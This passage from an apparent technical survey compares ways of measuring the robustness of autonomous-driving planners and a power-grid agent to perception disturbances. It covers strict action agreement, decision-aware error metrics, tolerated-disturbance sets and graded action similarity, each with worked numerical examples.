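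Results for passable and blocked cases should be reported separately, because a higher average can hide the loss of correct stops. Bulat and colleagues retrained a warehouse robot's navigation system, and its average decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. In a test with stacked cartons, which the training had not covered, the retrained robot passed through passable gaps without contact in all 35 attempts, up from 11 before. But it also drove into the cartons in all 15 attempts at a blocked gap, where it had previously stopped every time.

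A planner that handles one kind of hazard may fail at another. TF++ stopped at every blocked gap between parked cars, but it never waited in the 29 left turns across traffic where the gap was too short. To show that a planner's steadiness does not come from ignoring hazards, a tester needs at least one such pair for each kind of hazard in the scenarios.

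## Planners that fail although their changed action is justified

Under strict agreement, a planner fails whenever its action changes, even if the change is harmless or one that a good driver would make. A change can be harmless because the two actions are equally good. For example, a car approaching a stopped van on a wide one-way street may be able to pass on either side, and a slightly darker image may change which side the planner chooses.

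The disturbance can also make another action better. Suppose a car must be able to stop within the distance it can see, braking at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. If haze cuts that distance from 100 m to 80 m, the highest safe speed falls from about 105 km/h to 93 km/h. A planner driving at 105 km/h should then slow down, but under strict agreement it fails if it does. If the tester added the haze only to the images, slowing down has no benefit, but the planner cannot detect that.

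Finally, the planner may be correcting an earlier deviation. Suppose a gust turns a car by 1 degree on a straight road at 15 m/s. If the planner repeats the steering of the original run, the car drifts 26 cm sideways every second and uses up 0.85 m of spare room in just over three seconds. Steering back departs from the original run but keeps the car in its lane. Testers can recognise such corrections by comparing the planner's actions from the same position with and without the disturbance. For the other two cases, they need to know how good each action is.

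### Perception errors that leave the choice unchanged

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, analyse planners that give each action a utility, a number for how good the result would be in a given situation. Such a planner takes the action with the highest average utility over the situations that are possible according to its perception system.

Let p be the true probabilities of those situations, q the probabilities according to the perception system, and a\* the best action under p. The planner's preference for a\* over another action a is

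φ(q; a\*, a) = E_q[U(s, a\*)] − E_q[U(s, a)],

where E_q is the average under q. The planner still chooses a\* as long as this number is positive for every alternative.

In one example, a car 2 m wide drives along the middle of a road 6 m wide with a cone ahead. Going straight has a utility of −10 if the cone is within 1 m of the car's centreline and 0 otherwise. Braking hard always has a utility of −5. The cone is actually 2 to 3 m left of the centre, so going straight is better by 5. The perception system places it 0 to 1 m left of the centre, an error of 2 m, so braking appears better by 5 and the planner changes its action. If the system had placed the cone 2 to 3 m right of the centre, the error would have been 5 m, but going straight would still have appeared better by 5.

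Li and Yang explain the difference geometrically. They treat the probabilities as a vector, with one entry for each possible position of the cone, and each action's utilities likewise. An action's average utility is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If ΔU is the utility vector of a\* minus that of a, then φ is the inner product of q and ΔU. The planner changes its action when q crosses the plane on which this product is zero.

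Any error q − p is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The *planning-critical error* lies along ΔU, so it moves q towards the plane or away from it. The *planning-invariant error* lies parallel to the plane and leaves φ unchanged. When the system wrongly places the cone in front of the car, the planning-critical part makes up a third of the error's squared length. When it places the cone on the right, the whole error is planning-invariant.

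This division depends on the available actions. If the car could also swerve right, a cone on that side would matter. Li and Yang's metric therefore uses the alternative that gains the most on a\*:

I = min over a of [φ(q; a\*, a) − φ(p; a\*, a)].

The highest possible value is 0, because comparing a\* with itself always gives 0. Some critical errors increase the correct action's lead. In a second example, braking is correct and leads by 5/3, but the perception system is too certain that the cone is in the way, which raises the lead to 5. With only those two actions, I is 0.

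### What a changed action costs

Suppose a car comes up behind a bus at a stop. Waiting has a utility of −10 if the bus stays and 0 if it pulls away. Changing lanes has a utility of −4 either way, so the two actions have the same expected utility when the chance that the bus stays is 40%.

| | Near-tie | Clear choice | Serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance that the bus stays | 39% | 90% | 10% |
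| Perceived chance | 41% | 50% | 70% |
| Best action | Wait | Change lane | Wait |
| Its true lead | 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Its perceived lead | −0.1 | 1 | −3 |
| Action changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| I | −0.2 | −4 | −6 |
| Utility lost | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |

An error of 2 percentage points changes the action in the near-tie, but the new action scores only 0.1 worse. In the clear choice, an error of 40 points shifts the scores much more without changing the action. Counting changed actions gives the near-tie and the serious mistake equal weight, although the loss in score is 30 times as large for the serious mistake.

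The loss from a changed action is the difference in true score between the better action and the one chosen. An error can reverse the choice only if it is at least as large as that difference, so the loss can't be larger than the size of I. A tester with access to the planner's scores can therefore weight each changed action by its loss and report I separately to show where an unchanged decision came close to changing.

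An action can stay the same just before a large change. In a real scene from Li and Yang, the perception system reported a vehicle just ahead that didn't exist. The car was braking at 0.36 m/s² with or without the false vehicle, but the false vehicle changed the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from −0.72 to −76.4 m/s³. At that rate, braking would increase by more than 7 m/s² in a tenth of a second. A test that compared acceleration would pass the planner at this step and probably fail it at the next.

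Li and Yang also asked ten human drivers to judge pairs of scenes on which their metric disagreed with PKL, an older metric based on how much the planned movement changes. The drivers agreed with Li and Yang's metric in 61% of cases, a modest majority, so the size of the change in plan still gives some indication of how serious an error is.

These scores are reliable only if the planner's utilities are. In another test, a car travelling at 14 m/s needed about 30 m to stop, and the metric rated failing to detect an obstacle at 30 m as worse than failing to detect one at 20 m, because the car would hit the nearer one anyway. But braking at 4 m/s² over 20 m would cut the impact speed from 14 to about 6 m/s, which matters a great deal to the people involved. And if the utilities took no account of pedestrians, failing to detect one would give a perfect score of 0.

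Near-ties can also cause problems when they recur. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a simulated robot on a grid with two equally short routes to its goal. If it replans at every step, rounding errors alone can keep switching its first move, so it dithers at the fork. Howard suggests committing to a route for a short time or requiring a minimum advantage before switching. In the bus example, a minimum advantage of 0.5 would keep the car waiting when the reading rose from 39% to 41%. But if the first reading were 41%, the car would decide to change lane and keep to that decision when the reading fell to 39%.

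### Robustness as maintained performance

Robustness can also be defined by results alone, whatever the actions. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, quote the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, under which robust AI systems "maintain their level of performance, as intended by the developers, under any circumstances". The introduction to an ISO/IEC standard on neural networks (2023) describes the goal in similar terms. A draft of the next part in that series uses "stability" for producing the same output under specified disturbances, so strict agreement is a test of stability in the standards' terms.

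Nobody can test a system under "any circumstances", so Schnitzer and colleagues replace the phrase with a list of conditions. Their example is a system that marks the railway track in camera images for a driverless train. Experts set a minimum score for each condition the train may meet, such as sensor noise, bad weather or dust on the lens, based on how likely and how serious the condition is. The system is robust if it reaches every minimum, even if its output changes. For example, two outputs that each miss a different tenth of the track could get the same score.

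Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, measure how wide a range of disturbances a system can tolerate. If ε describes the disturbance and C the cost of the resulting drive, the tolerated set is

S = {ε : average of C under ε < c},

where the designer chooses the limit c. The larger S is, the more robust the system.

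They applied this to a planner that predicts how the nearest road user will move. The disturbance changed that road user's last recorded acceleration by up to 5 m/s² and its steering rate by up to π radians per second. The paper gives no units, so the units here are the usual ones. They compared a baseline planner with designs that respond to uncertain predictions by keeping further away or by staying closer to the centre of the lane. Each response used one of two measures of uncertainty, A or B. The table shows the share of disturbances that each design tolerated over 12,452 samples from nuScenes.

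| Planner | Judged by overall driving | Judged by distance from others |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Keeps away, A | 0% | 3.6% |
| Keeps away, B | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Keeps to lane, A | 100% | 0% |
| Keeps to lane, B | 100% | 0% |

The lane-keeping planners were robust to every disturbance by one measure and to none by the other. This supports Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), who argue in a paper on the EU's AI Act that a system's robustness depends on which kind of performance one measures.

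The planner's cost weights explain the lane-keeping result. The planner multiplies the cost of a predicted collision by σ, the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost of leaving the lane by 1/(1 − σ). Relative to lane-keeping, collisions therefore have at most a quarter of the weight they have in the baseline. With so little weight on collisions, errors in predicting where another vehicle will go have little effect on the planner. A test of maintained performance can therefore favour planners that give little weight to other vehicles, as a test of strict agreement does, unless the chosen measure penalises this.

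### Unchanged actions or unchanged results

An advantage of comparing actions is that the tester needs no measure of good driving. Comparing results requires first deciding how to weigh safety against progress and comfort, and the table above shows how much the comparison depends on that decision.

The argument for judging planners by results is that passengers and pedestrians are affected by where the car goes, not by whether it would have chosen the same action in other conditions. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) ask whether it matters that a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian if it brakes in time. They simulated perception errors in Apollo 3.5 and ran each experiment at least 30 times. When a pedestrian crossed the road, random errors in the pedestrian's position, with a standard deviation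 of up to 12% of the distance, hardly affected how close the car came, although smaller errors did make its behaviour more consistent. A test that required the same action every time would therefore have penalised differences that had little effect on safety.

Other errors were dangerous. If the software kept losing track of the crossing pedestrian, it could not estimate the person's speed and failed to brake. When following another vehicle, the car handled frequent short gaps in detection but not long ones. A score based on results captures these differences directly.

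But results can hide a near miss. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian at 1.5 m in the original run and at 0.2 m in the perturbed run. A tester who counts only collisions would find no difference between the runs, but one who compares the steering would. Measuring the distance also helps, but averaging it over many scenes can still hide the near miss. Deglurkar and colleagues accept an average loss of distance of up to 0.02, or 2 cm if they measure in metres. A planner that came a metre closer in 1% of scenes and was unaffected in the rest would lose only 1 cm on average.

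The two approaches can rank different planners first, as *CROP* found on its simulated highway, so a tester can't use one in place of the other.

### Grading how much an action changed

A graded measure captures how different the new action is, not only whether it changed. A tolerance such as the one in *DeepTest* has two grades, acceptable and unacceptable. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) uses a finer scale for a program that manages a simulated power grid by switching connections at substations.

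Their similarity score is (C + V)/2. V is the share of substations that both actions affect, averaged over the two actions. C is the corresponding share of individual switching changes, with half credit for changes that are almost the same. Suppose each action makes two changes at the same substation. One change is identical in both actions, and the other gets half credit because it involves the same line but connects it to a different bar. C is then (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75, V is 1, and the similarity is 0.875.

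Tjhay and colleagues disturbed the program's readings without changing the grid itself. The results are averages over 35 simulated episodes.

| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions | Reward, compared with no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 80% chance of a new one at each step | 26.6 | 0.004 | Over 90% |
| Calculated shifts of up to 10% at every step | 1.7 | 0.240 | Over 90% |
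| Attacker trained to pick its moments | 53.4 | 0.025 | Below 30% |

The agreement rate was about 97% under the random faults and 95% under the trained attacker, yet reward collapsed only under the attacker. Similarity would have been misleading too, because the attacker's changed actions were about six times as similar to the originals as those caused by random faults. The attacker could choose when to strike, and neither measure takes account of how much a particular moment matters. (It could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, so its disturbances were not all small.)

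Total reward also barely reflected the extra switches that the program made under the random faults. The program achieved nearly the same result but earned much less reward per action. Similarly, a car that brakes unnecessarily could still arrive safely and almost on time.

For driving, the score would have to measure the distance between actions instead of counting shared parts. Braking at 3.0 m/s² and braking at 3.1 m/s² have no setting in common but are almost the same action. The score would also have to account for the space around the car. A sideways difference of 0.3 m uses up a fifth of a 1.5 m gap, but three quarters of a 0.4 m gap beside a cyclist. Direction matters too, since braking less than in the original run is usually worse when the car is approaching an obstacle, while braking more may be worse when a lorry is close behind.

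Even then, passing a van on the left and passing it on the right would get a low similarity score, although both may be equally good. Similarity should therefore only supplement an estimate of how much worse each change makes the driving.

Tjhay and colleagues also track whether the grid returns to the state it would have been in without the disturbance. In one episode it did so in about 20 steps after a large deviation, but took about 200 steps to come close after a smaller one. They compare states by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which would not work for map coordinates because two cars 2 m apart and 1 km from the origin would score at least 0.999998 out of 1. The sideways distance between the two paths suits driving better, because it should shrink if the planner changed its steering to correct an earlier deviation.
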